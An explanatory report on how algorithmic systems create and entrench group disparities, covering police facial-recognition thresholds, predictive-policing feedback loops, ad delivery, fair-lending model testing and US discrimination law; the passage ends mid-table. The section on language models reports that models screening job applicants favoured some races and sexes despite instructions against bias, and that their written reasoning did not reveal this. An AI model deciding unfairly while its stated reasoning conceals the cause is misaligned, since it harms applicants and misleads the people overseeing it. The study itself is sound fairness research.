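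Suppose the scores of non-matching faces follow bell curves of the same width in two groups, and group B's average is half a standard deviation higher than group A's. The thresholds below are in standard deviations above group A's average:

| Threshold | False positive rate, group A | False positive rate, group B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.62% | 0.49 points | 4.6 |

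Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 shrinks the gap between the two groups' false-flag rates by almost nine-tenths but increases their ratio. For every 10,000 people from each group who walk past, the system wrongly flags 441 more people in group B than in group A at the lower threshold, and 49 more at the higher one. The ratio grows because a bell curve falls proportionally faster further from its center, and the threshold is half a standard deviation further out for group A. A police force can therefore cite the smaller gap to argue that the higher threshold is fairer, while a critic can cite the larger ratio to argue that it is less fair.

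Thresholds of 2 for group A and 2.5 for group B would give both groups a false positive rate of 2.3%, but applying them would require knowing the group of everyone who walked past. Some researchers still test face recognition with a separate threshold for each group. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) discourages this practice because it makes systems look fairer than they are. The international standard for these tests recommends one threshold for everyone.

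The size of the disparity also depends on which software an organisation chooses. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports that one system's false match rate on real photographs was 8.7 times as high for Indian faces as for white faces. In each of seven openly available systems, the highest rate for any group was between 2.8 and 3.6 times the lowest.

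### The threshold at Essex Police

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024, with software from Corsight. An early assessment of the effects on equality said the force would set the match threshold at 0.6 or above, because false positive rates were equitable at that level. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses 'incoherent' facial recognition assessment*, that figure came from tests of a different program, made by NEC and used by police in London and South Wales. Each program has its own scale of scores, so a threshold that gives equitable false positive rates in one may not do so in another. The force told Computer Weekly that its contract required the supplier to ensure sufficient testing, but did not explain why it had relied on results for another program.

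The force did not use 0.6 in practice either. The threshold was 55 out of 100 in every deployment, according to *Equality impact assessment* by Jennings (2026), the detective superintendent who authorises the deployments. Jennings acknowledges that a threshold is specific to the software.

The first detailed tests of the Corsight program appeared in March 2026. For National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), researchers ran it on videos from 2022, in which 401 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each. To count false alerts, they compared the volunteers with about 180,000 police custody photographs of other people. The table gives the share of walks that produced a false alert:

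| Threshold | Black volunteers | Asian volunteers | White volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.98% | 3.27% | 0.30% |
| 45 | 3.52% | 0.71% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 1.71% | 0.20% | 0.00% |
| 55 | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0.00% |

When the threshold rose from 40 to 45, the gap between Black and white volunteers fell from 6.7 points to 3.4, while the ratio rose from 23 to 29. This is the same pattern as in the bell-curve example, but the white volunteers had only about two false alerts at 45, so one more would have lowered the ratio to about 20.

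The laboratory considered the program equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. However, that threshold produced only seven false alerts, involving three people, and the published rates imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them. With so few people affected, the test could easily have missed a real disparity. At thresholds of 50 and below, the differences were significant.

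Whether the program is judged equitable also depends on the size of the watchlist, because a longer list gives each passer-by more chances of a false match. At a threshold of 50, the laboratory estimated that 0.267% of Black women would set off a false alert with 18,000 images on the list, and 0.027% with 1,800. National guidance suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000 (0.1%), so the laboratory judged the program equitable with the shorter list but not with the longer one, even though the ratio between groups' false-alert rates would be the same. Essex has used watchlists of about 2,000 on average.

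A higher threshold also makes the program miss more people who are on the watchlist, and it may miss some groups more than others. At a threshold of 45, the program recognised 97% of Black men and 92% of white men on the watchlist. At 55, it recognised 94% and 86%, so this gap widened as the gap in false alerts narrowed. The differences at 55 were small enough to be due to chance.

Essex Police also commissioned a University of Cambridge study, in which 188 actors walked past the force's cameras in Chelmsford. The system recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at the threshold of 55, compared with 89% in the laboratory's test, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition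 camera use after study finds racial bias*. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, said that an offender passing the cameras was therefore more likely to be caught if they were Black.

Four of the six people whom the system misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. If each misidentified person had a one-in-four chance of being Black, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. The Cambridge researchers wrote that chance alone was unlikely to explain the result. Yet Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that neither of the two studies found evidence of disproportionate false identifications.

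Essex Police stopped its facial recognition deployments in August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days. One had a score of 55.19, so a threshold of 60 would have prevented it. Another scored 75.46 and came from a side-on picture of a missing child. The third involved a very low-quality watchlist picture. The force responded by raising the minimum face size that the system accepts, both on camera and on the watchlist.

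ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) show that the force's ethics advisers told it not to ignore either study, to ask both teams why their results differed, and to keep testing the system in Essex. The police's chief scientific adviser advised against going below 50, except in exceptional circumstances, or above 55. The force kept 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026. By Corsight's account, in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, the next 22 deployments scanned 353,000 faces without a false match.

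### Whose faces go through the system

The demographic makeup of a watchlist affects how often the system falsely matches people who are not on it. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) notes that false matches are significantly more likely between two people in the same demographic group. Suppose false matches occurred only within groups, and were equally likely for every such pair. A watchlist with 1,500 images of one group and 500 of another would still give passers-by in the first group three times the false positive rate of those in the second. The custody photographs in the laboratory's test were one-third Black, one-third Asian and one-third white. Essex Police does not routinely record the demographic makeup of its watchlists, so nobody can tell how closely they resemble the set used in the test.

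Officers can also choose whom to scan. In South Wales, they can photograph someone with a phone and search for the face in police databases, mainly to identify people who cannot or will not give their names. In 2025, 24% of the people they scanned were from ethnic minorities, compared with about 7% of the area's population and 11% of the people arrested there. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained these figures through a freedom of information request. The Guardian published them in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026).

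The size of the disparity depends on the benchmark. People from ethnic minorities were about 4.2 times as likely to be scanned as white people relative to their share of the population, and about 2.6 times as likely relative to their share of arrests. Neither benchmark is ideal, because the population includes many people whom officers never meet, and arrests may reflect earlier decisions about whom to stop. About one scan in ten concerned a suspected missing person, and officers also used the software to identify the dead.

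Officers scanned only 257 adults and 14 children, so the 24% represents about 65 people. With 271 scans, chance would typically move a share of 11% by about 2 points, too little to explain a rise to 24%. But breaking the scans down by officer, place or reason would often leave only a handful of people in each category. South Wales Police said that the figures raised "concerns about disproportionality" and that it was reviewing its approach, though it stressed that use of the technology was in its infancy. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, had used the same word in its *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* (2025), and gave feedback on the pilot instead of formal recommendations. Big Brother Watch had already complained in 2024 that the trial data showed disproportionate scanning of ethnic minorities.

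More accurate software would not change whom officers choose to scan. Any disparity in the software's errors also multiplies the disparity in scanning. If officers scan innocent people in one group four times as often as those in another, and each scan is twice as likely to produce a false match, innocent people in the first group are eight times as likely to be wrongly matched. Handheld scanning is spreading, and 100 officers in London's Metropolitan Police were trying it in November 2026, according to Big Brother Watch (2026).

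### How people act on scores

An alert or a risk score usually goes to a person who decides what to do, and that person can create a disparity that the system did not have. Suppose a system flags 100 innocent people in each of two groups of equal size, and reviewers catch 60 of the mistakes in group A but only 30 in group B. Then 40 people in group A and 70 in group B face wrongful decisions. Review can also remove a disparity. If the system flags 100 innocent people in group A and 200 in group B, and reviewers catch 20 and 120 of the mistakes, 80 people in each group face wrongful decisions.

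Reviewers catch few mistakes if they treat the output as proof. In November 2026, inspectors of police forces in England and Wales found that some investigators using facial recognition to search for people after an incident did not know that a match was only a lead, and that a few officers had relied on matches too heavily (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). The inspectors also noted that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so over-reliance puts them at greater risk of wrongful arrest.

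People may also respond to the same score differently depending on whom it describes. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online workers to read short profiles of criminal defendants and predict how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Only some workers saw a risk score. Seeing the scores led workers to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. Even with the scores, workers made less accurate predictions than the algorithm alone, and they were poor at judging its accuracy. The workers were not judges and their answers affected no one, so the experiment shows a way scores can widen a disparity but not how much they do so in court.

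*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied real judges in Virginia, where the state had introduced risk scores to help them sentence people convicted of certain felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges remained lenient with young defendants despite their higher scores. The algorithm scored young people higher because they reoffend more often, while judges have traditionally been lenient with them because they consider them less culpable. This leniency reduced a disparity by age, but it also gave up some of the predictive value of the scores.

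Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, narrowed a racial disparity in a similar way. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a worker sees a score estimating the child's risk of later being removed from home, and decides whether the county should investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of these decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation was 9 percentage points under the workers' decisions, and would have been 20 points under the algorithm alone.

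In interviews, the workers said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations. The comparison does not show that they picked the right cases, since a smaller gap could also come from missing some children in danger. But other evidence suggests that they could recognise bad scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when a technical fault made the county's system display some incorrect scores. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

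The Allegheny workers had an advantage over the participants in Green and Chen's experiment because they were experienced and could use details of the allegation that the algorithm did not have. Human review is most likely to help when reviewers have relevant information of their own, understand what the score leaves out and have time to disagree with it. It is likely to harm when they have little to rely on besides the score and their own assumptions about the person. An organisation can find out whether review is helping or harming by recording every override, comparing the override rates for each group and checking a sample of the cases afterwards.

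### Predictive policing and feedback

A disparity can sustain itself when decisions determine what data an organisation collects next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this. Predictive policing systems use records of past crime to decide where to send officers. If officers then record the crimes they discover, the system receives more records from the places it sends them to.

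Suppose two neighbourhoods, A and B, have the same amount of crime, but the police start with 60 recorded crimes in A and 40 in B. The system sends each patrol to A or B with a probability equal to that neighbourhood's share of the records, and half of all patrols find a crime:

1. Of the next 100 patrols, about 60 go to A and 40 to B.
2. They find about 30 crimes in A and 20 in B.
3. The police now have 90 records from A and 60 from B, so A's share is still 60%.

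The new data seem to confirm the forecast, although the neighbourhoods are identical. More patrols will not correct the error, and people who commit crimes in A remain 1.5 times as likely to be caught.

If one neighbourhood has more crime, the error grows. Suppose the police start with 50 records from each, and a patrol finds a crime 60% of the time in A and 40% of the time in B. Patrols in proportion to crime would then be split 60 to 40. But because a neighbourhood's patrols are proportional to its records, A's records always grow 1.5 times as fast as B's in percentage terms. By the time B's records have multiplied by 4, A's have multiplied by 4^1.5, or 8. Leaving chance variation aside, the totals develop like this:

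| Patrols so far | Records from A | Records from B | A's share of the next patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| About 960 | 400 | 200 | 67% |
| About 7,100 | 3,200 | 800 | 80% |
| About 96,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 91% |

A's share keeps rising towards 100%. With 20 patrols a day, it would reach 80% in about a year and 91% in about 13 years.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the prediction software unchanged. The police discard some of the crimes they discover before adding the rest to the records, and they discard a larger share from places they patrol more often. If A receives 80% of patrols, they keep only 20% of the crimes they find there and 80% of those they find in B. For every 100 patrols, the 80 in A find 48 crimes, and the police keep an average of 9.6. The 20 in B find 8 crimes, and the police keep an average of 6.4. A's share of the new records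 is then 60%, the same as its share of crime. Including crimes that residents report also weakens the feedback loop, because these reports don't depend on where officers are, but Ensign and colleagues found that reports alone do not remove it. Residents of different neighbourhoods may also report crime at different rates.

The result is a proof about a simplified model, and the feedback loop depends on which records a police force uses. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) analysed a Los Angeles trial that randomly alternated between forecasts from an algorithm and from human analysts, and found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests. However, the algorithm predicted burglary and car crime, which victims often report, and the comparison can't reveal a disparity common to both sets of forecasts.

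### How advert delivery produces a disparity

Markets can create a disparity that neither the advertiser nor the platform intended. For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) placed a Facebook advert for careers in science and technology in 191 countries. They targeted both sexes, but the advert reached over 20% more men than women. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click on it, so the algorithm was not simply responding to a lack of interest among women.

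Lambrecht and Tucker attribute the gap to price. Advertisers bid against each other to show people adverts, and women are more expensive to reach because other advertisers value them highly. Suppose a thousand views cost $12 for men and $15 for women. An advertiser that spends $150 on each sex gets 12,500 views from men and 10,000 from women. A platform that looks for the cheapest views will move more of the money to men and widen the gap. An employer that wants equal numbers has to pay extra to reach women or run separate campaigns for each sex, but platforms may restrict separate campaigns for job adverts to prevent discrimination.

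Besides price, an advert's content can create a disparity. In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought Facebook adverts with the same target audience and found that the content alone changed who saw them. Adverts for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female, and adverts for jobs in the lumber industry reached one that was 90% male. About 75% of the people who saw adverts for taxi jobs were Black.

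Facebook favours showing people adverts it predicts they will respond to, so it can reproduce existing differences in who does which job. To check whether viewers' reactions were causing the skew in delivery, Ali and colleagues made some images almost transparent, so that a computer could analyse them but people could not see them. Delivery was skewed in much the same way as with visible images, which suggests that Facebook's software had classified the images and predicted who would be interested. An advertiser that checks only the audience it selected would miss this disparity. Meta, Facebook's owner, has since changed how it delivers some kinds of advert.

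### Prompts and context in language models

Companies that use a language model usually adapt it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not normally see. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models the same information about 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. The placement changed how the models described people and how they ranked them in decisions. Several companies may add to the same system prompt without seeing one another's additions, so the company that finally uses the model may not know everything that affects its answers.

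Realistic details can also produce a disparity that does not appear in simpler tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to decide which job applicants should get an interview. Instructions to avoid bias had seemed to work in simple tests. But when Karvonen and Marks added context an employer might supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points by race or sex, despite the instructions against bias. The gaps favoured Black over white applicants and women over men in every model they tested.

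The direction of these gaps may not hold for newer models, but the experiment revealed a cause that an audit of the model alone would miss. The instruction to be selective works like a threshold, and when most applicants pass, a model has little chance to treat similar applicants differently. Removing names may not be enough, because the models also inferred race from details such as the college an applicant had attended. Their written reasoning did not show that this had affected the decision.

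Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by identifying the patterns of activity inside the models that were associated with race and sex, and neutralising them while the model assessed each applicant. An employer can do this only if it has access to the model's internals, which most companies that sell models do not give their customers. An employer without that access can still test the complete prompt it intends to use on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, and repeat the test whenever the prompt changes.

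## How do an organisation's structure and incentives keep a disparity in place?

A disparity can persist long after an organisation has measured it, because the staff who find it often cannot change the system, and the executives who can may have little reason to. The most detailed evidence comes from US lenders, which have tested their models for discrimination for decades. For a study of fair lending programmes, Black and colleagues asked 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators how this testing is done in practice.

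US financial regulators can send examiners into a lender's offices to inspect its practices even if nobody has complained, whereas the agency that enforces employment discrimination law acts almost entirely on complaints. Interviewees said that the financial regulators' examinations drove their work more than lawsuits did. A lawyer at one lender said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". An interviewee who knew the insurance industry had seen no regular testing there.

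The interviews did not include small lenders or state regulators, and interviewees whose work is legally sensitive may have described it favourably. The interviews are better evidence of how lenders make decisions than of how much disparity results.

### How lenders sort and test their models

Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending. Procedures varied, but a typical one had five steps:

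1. Staff rate each model's risk. Models that decide who gets a loan or at what price receive the closest scrutiny.
2. They review the features. Some lenders keep a red list of features that no model may use, a yellow list that needs further analysis, and a green list with a clear link to creditworthiness.
3. They measure the disparity in the riskiest models, for example with impact ratios.
4. If the disparity is too large by the lender's own standard, they look for a less discriminatory algorithm.
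5. If the lender keeps the original model, they write a memo for the regulator that lists its features, performance and test results, and explains why the lender rejected any alternatives.

A disparity can persist when lenders do not test for it. One lender often skipped statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data, partly because its lawyer was not sure what the lender would change if it found a gap. Lenders also tested mainly for disparities by race and sex, although the law covers other characteristics, such as age. An engineer said firms had little interest in testing for the rest because regulators accepted what the firms were already doing.

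Another lender considered any disparity justified if it did not widen the historical gap in default rates. It argued, reasonably, that if 6% of its white borrowers and 10% of its Black borrowers had defaulted, a model that predicted 6% for both groups would probably underestimate the lender's losses.

But the disparity may be avoidable even when the averages match. Two models can both predict an average default rate of 10% for Black applicants and still lead to different numbers of approvals, because approvals depend on how many applicants have a predicted risk below the threshold. Past default rates may also partly reflect the lender's own terms, since higher interest makes a loan harder to repay.

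### Removing one feature or building thousands of models

Most interviewees who described a search for a less discriminatory algorithm relied on "drop-one" analysis. Staff remove one feature, retrain the model and check whether the disparity has narrowed without too much loss of performance. They then put the feature back and remove the next one.

With 50 features, this method produces 50 alternatives. It does not cover the 1,225 ways to remove two features at once, or any change to the model's settings. This matters most in complex models, where several features may carry the same information, so dropping only one may change little.

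A few lenders built thousands of models with different features and settings, and chose the one with the smallest disparity among those that performed within 1% or 2% of the original. An engineer at another lender said its newer method, which trained neural networks against each other, had much more effect than drop-one analysis. None of these interviewees gave figures for how much disparity their methods removed.

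Lenders kept using drop-one analysis partly because regulators had accepted it and had not fully approved the newer methods. An engineer who tried to improve the procedure said the fair lending team became defensive. If a lender's legal position is that it already does everything necessary, proposing an improvement can look like admitting that its current efforts are inadequate.

### How much accuracy a lender will give up

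Lenders also have to decide how much performance they will give up for a smaller disparity. Regulators had set no figure, so staff usually debated it case by case. One interviewee called the question "the source of half of my misery in life". A former regulator had seen several companies that accepted no loss of performance.

A strict limit is especially restrictive when combined with drop-one analysis, because removing a feature usually lowers a model's accuracy at least a little. A lender that searches only this way and accepts no loss of accuracy will rarely find an alternative, even if one exists.

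Some modellers reportedly treated a change of 0.000001 in the AUC as meaningful. If every defaulter is paired with every borrower who repays, a lender's AUC is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the defaulter as riskier. With 5,000 defaulters and 95,000 borrowers who repay, there are 475 million pairs, so a change of 0.000001 is a change of 475 pairs. One defaulter moving past 475 repaying borrowers in the ranking could cause it.

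Others used the KS statistic, which measures how well a model separates borrowers who default from those who repay. A KS of 0.50 could mean, for example, that some threshold screens out 70% of defaulters but only 20% of people who repay. One interviewee described modellers with a baseline of 0.50 who would reject alternatives that scored 0.48 or 0.49.

The same interviewee pointed out that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as it ages before they retrain it. If those percentages apply to the KS, a lender would keep using the model until its KS fell to 0.488 or 0.475. The lender would therefore accept a KS of 0.49 from an ageing model but reject a new model with the same KS and a smaller disparity.

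Modellers could reply that the two losses add up. A model that starts at 0.49 and then loses 5% ends at about 0.466, while one that starts at 0.50 ends at 0.475. A small drop in score can also be expensive. If a lender makes $2 billion of loans a year and a weaker model raises its loan losses from 3.0% to 3.1% of that sum, the lender loses another $2 million. These are reasons to estimate what an alternative would cost, but not to reject every model with a slightly lower score.

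### Why model builders do not see the test results

Many lenders separate the people who build models from those who test them for discrimination. The builders belong to what banks call the first line of defence, and the testers to the second. Only the testers may see data on applicants' race, ethnicity or sex.

Lenders must avoid disparate treatment as well as disparate impact, and many of their lawyers think that a model builder who uses data on race, even to reduce a disparity, risks breaking the law. Black and colleagues disagree with this reading, but as long as a lender's lawyers hold it, keeping the data from model builders seems the safe choice.

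The separation between builders and testers makes a disparity harder to fix. An engineer explained that when a model failed the disparate impact test, its builders could not see the analysis, so "they would just be told to change the model". They had to guess at a change, send the model back and wait for another result. The testers had to learn how a complex model worked before they could test it. Some interviewees were so frustrated by this arrangement that they left their jobs.

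Some lenders have begun to relax the separation. At a few, the first line finishes its best-performing model and only then tests it for disparate impact. Another lender gives its builders an automatic tool that estimates a model's disparity without revealing anyone's race. The lender limits how often they can use it, because its lawyer feared that someone who ran 150 versions through the tool could infer the demographic information.

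Limiting how many versions of a model a builder can check reduces the opportunity for d-hacking, but it also restricts the search for a better model. A builder who can check only ten versions may stop long before further attempts stop being worthwhile.

Keeping demographic data out of a model can preserve a measurable error. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of one online lender, reports that the lender's model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Loans to women were more profitable than loans to men, and loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other racial groups. Adding sex and race to the model would correct both errors, but according to the audit, this would violate fair lending law. Adding race would also raise Black borrowers' estimated risk, so the restriction does not always work against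 the group a lender is trying to protect.

### Who can turn down a fairer model

The fair lending team can recommend a less discriminatory algorithm, but executives on the business side decide whether to use it. An engineer told Black and colleagues that company policy allowed an executive to keep the original model and accept the legal risk if they decided the alternative was not worth its cost. Business staff also had the final say on how much performance an alternative could lose and still count as viable.

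Suppose a fairer model would cost a lender $2 million a year. If executives estimate a 2% chance each year that keeping the old model will lead to a $50 million penalty, the expected penalty is $1 million a year, and they save money by keeping it. If regular examinations raise the chance to 10%, the expected penalty is $5 million a year, and switching is cheaper. Harm to applicants who are refused loans affects this calculation only through the penalty.

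A lawyer at one lender did not believe that the law expected lenders to make unprofitable decisions. Executives also have reasons for caution besides profit. They answer to staff who manage the risk that a model will misjudge borrowers and cause losses, and a change that narrows the gap for one group can widen it for another. An engineer described having to consider a "2 by 7 matrix" of groups, which makes it hard to reduce every disparity at once.

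Some lenders took the absence of a prescribed standard as permission to try better methods, while others did only enough to satisfy an examiner. One interviewee saw a large gap between wanting to demonstrate an effort and wanting to find a better model. Even with regulators watching, fair lending staff relied on personal persuasion. One lawyer, for example, asked colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the company was doing.

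Since these interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate impact from its main rule on equal credit. Executives may now see less legal risk than the interviewees did, so lenders may test less than the study describes.

### Companies without regular examinations

Technology companies outside lending seldom face such examinations, and many have no set procedure for fairness. For *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on machine learning products and surveyed 267 others. Only 21% of survey respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave fairness none. Interviewees often learned of serious problems from customer complaints or news reports.

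Teams usually tried to fix fairness problems by changing the data. Of the about 56 survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix one, 73% said the team had collected more training data. This may work if a group is rare in the records, but not if the cause is the target or the threshold. Some teams changed something other than the data. One team's image captioning system kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so the team replaced both words with "healthcare professional".

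For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on the responsible use of AI. Responsibility was often unclear. Eleven of those interviewed did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and some could not fit it into their performance reviews. Employers mostly judged success by revenue and usually acted only under outside pressure. To get managers' attention, some practitioners asked what would happen if ProPublica, the news organisation that published *Machine Bias*, found out about a problem.

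Even a dedicated fairness team may be unable to delay a product. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on ethics at technology companies. Product teams usually welcomed the ethics workers' advice but often asked for it only after training a model, when a major change would delay the launch. One former employee said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

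Company targets made such advice harder to follow. A former intern at a company that made money from users' attention had to look for proof that harmful content would cost more than the measures to reduce it, but never saw evidence that strong. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on, and the same intern had three managers in three months.

Product managers may not know that their company has a fairness team. Ali, Christin and colleagues used personal networks to contact ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a team for responsible or ethical AI at their company. These replies suggest a problem but are too few to show how common it is.

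To get around these obstacles, fairness staff adapt their work to what the company already values. One interviewee rarely used the word "fairness" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) describes practitioners who attached fairness work to existing habits, such as numerical evaluation, but worried that this compromised the fairness work. A disparity that the usual metrics do not capture would still be hard to raise.

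Companies have reasons for these priorities. A director at a large technology company argued that a small fairness team could not audit every product, and that each product team already had its own standards and launch reviews. Some of the teams that Holstein and colleagues studied feared that a fix would have unexpected side effects. One developer said that users notice when a system gets worse for them, even if its overall measurements improve.

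The problem may have eased at some companies. A few people in both *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* and *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* described formal reviews, including mandatory assessments at the start of a project. But practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) said their employers still rewarded speed and accuracy and treated bias as an acceptable operational risk. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on 26 interviews across 23 countries, also found a need for agreed definitions and formal procedures.

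The contrast with lending suggests that regular examinations make companies test more. These interview studies did not compare outcomes at examined and unexamined companies, so they do not show whether the tests reduced disparities. Banks differ from technology companies in other ways, including their long experience with statistical models and the clear yes-or-no decisions that many of those models support.

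### How engineers use fairness toolkits

Toolkits such as Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 make it easy to calculate a disparity, but an engineer still has to choose the right calculation and know what to do with the result. When ethics staff recommended toolkits, some engineers asked what score they needed, such as 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer.

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues watched people use the two toolkits for the first time. Eleven practitioners completed the study, building a model to identify school pupils who needed extra tutoring. Nine assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. None of the seven considered whether other features could stand in for the ones they had dropped.

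The toolkits also influenced what the models predicted. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. Suppose grades run from 0 to 20 and the pass mark is 10. A model that predicts only "pass" or "fail" puts a pupil heading for a 9 in the same category as one heading for a 2, although the second probably needs more help. The switch can change who gets tutoring before anyone has measured a disparity.

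Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to reason through the consequences of the chosen measures. They had limited time and an unfamiliar dataset, so they might be more careful at work. But several said they would look for a quick solution there too, as did 14 of 24 people who answered that question in a separate survey. Only 5 of 31 survey respondents said their organisation had a defined process for fairness.

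Toolkits can still make engineers more aware of the problem. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) gave 30 practitioners a task in which a hospital wanted to predict which patients it would have to readmit. The ten who had no practical experience with fairness methods did not at first consider fairness on their own. After a tutorial on one of the toolkits, they discussed unfair results and possible remedies in a second task.

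Six of the 10 beginners accepted the toolkits' results without asking whether the measures suited the task, as did 4 of the 9 participants with some experience and 2 of the 11 with the most. Participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or colleagues from other fields tended to choose measures to fit the case. The study was too small to separate the effect of those discussions from other differences between the participants.

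Even an engineer who uses a toolkit well may not be able to act on the result. Participants often said they could point out a harm, but the decision to use the model belonged to whoever had requested it. One worried about how the public would react if a company admitted to deliberately changing some of a model's outputs to correct a disparity. A company that shares this worry may prefer to leave the disparity in place.

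### When an organisation buys its system

When an organisation buys a system, the responsibility for finding and fixing a disparity is split between the buyer and the vendor. Black and colleagues note that US fair lending laws cover lenders but not the companies that sell credit scores. A lender can measure the disparity in its own decisions but can't retrain a score it bought. The vendor can, but it may not know each lender's threshold or which applicants the lender refuses. The lender and the vendor can therefore each treat testing as the other's job.

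Essex Police cited its supplier's contractual duty to ensure that the facial recognition software was tested, and some New York employers posted their vendor's audit as their own.

A vendor's tests can be genuine and still miss a disparity at one of its customers. An employer that relied on pymetrics' checks would not have known whether its positions were among those with an adverse impact. To find out, someone had to examine the recommendations made for real applicants to each job.

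These cases show that vendor and buyer can both fail to take responsibility for testing, but not how often this happens. They could prevent it by agreeing in the contract who will test the system on the buyer's applicants, at the threshold the buyer will use, and who will pay for any changes. A vendor that insists on such terms may lose business to one that does not. Even so, one practitioner interviewed by Rakova and colleagues wondered whether to turn away customers who would not agree to an assessment before using a system.

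## What does the law allow an organisation to do about a disparity it has found?

In the United States, an organisation that finds a disparity faces legal risk whether it acts or not. People harmed by an unjustified disparity may sue for disparate impact if the organisation leaves it in place, and other people may sue for disparate treatment if it corrects the disparity by taking race or sex into account. The organisation has the most legal freedom when it changes a rule for everyone before assessing anyone, although the federal government now disputes even some of those changes.

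### The firefighters' exams in Ricci v. DeStefano

The Supreme Court addressed this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave written and oral exams to firefighters who wanted promotion. These were the pass rates:

| Exam | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

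Every impact ratio was below 0.6. The city could promote only the highest scorers, and no Black candidate ranked high enough for the vacancies. The city threw the results out after some firefighters threatened to sue if it used them and others threatened to sue if it did not.

Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued and won by five votes to four. The Court held that discarding the exam results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A low impact ratio is not enough, because it satisfies only the first step of the three-step test. New Haven also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. The Court found strong evidence of neither. Justice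 Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, would have let an employer discard results if it had good cause to think the exam could not be justified.

One proposed alternative was to count the written exam for 30% of the score instead of 60%. The Court saw no evidence that this would be equally valid, and warned that changing the weights after seeing the results could violate a separate ban on altering test scores because of race. But it said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

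### Which corrections are safer

Lawyers usually consider a correction safer the less it uses race or sex to decide individual cases:

| Correction | How it uses race or sex | Usual view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
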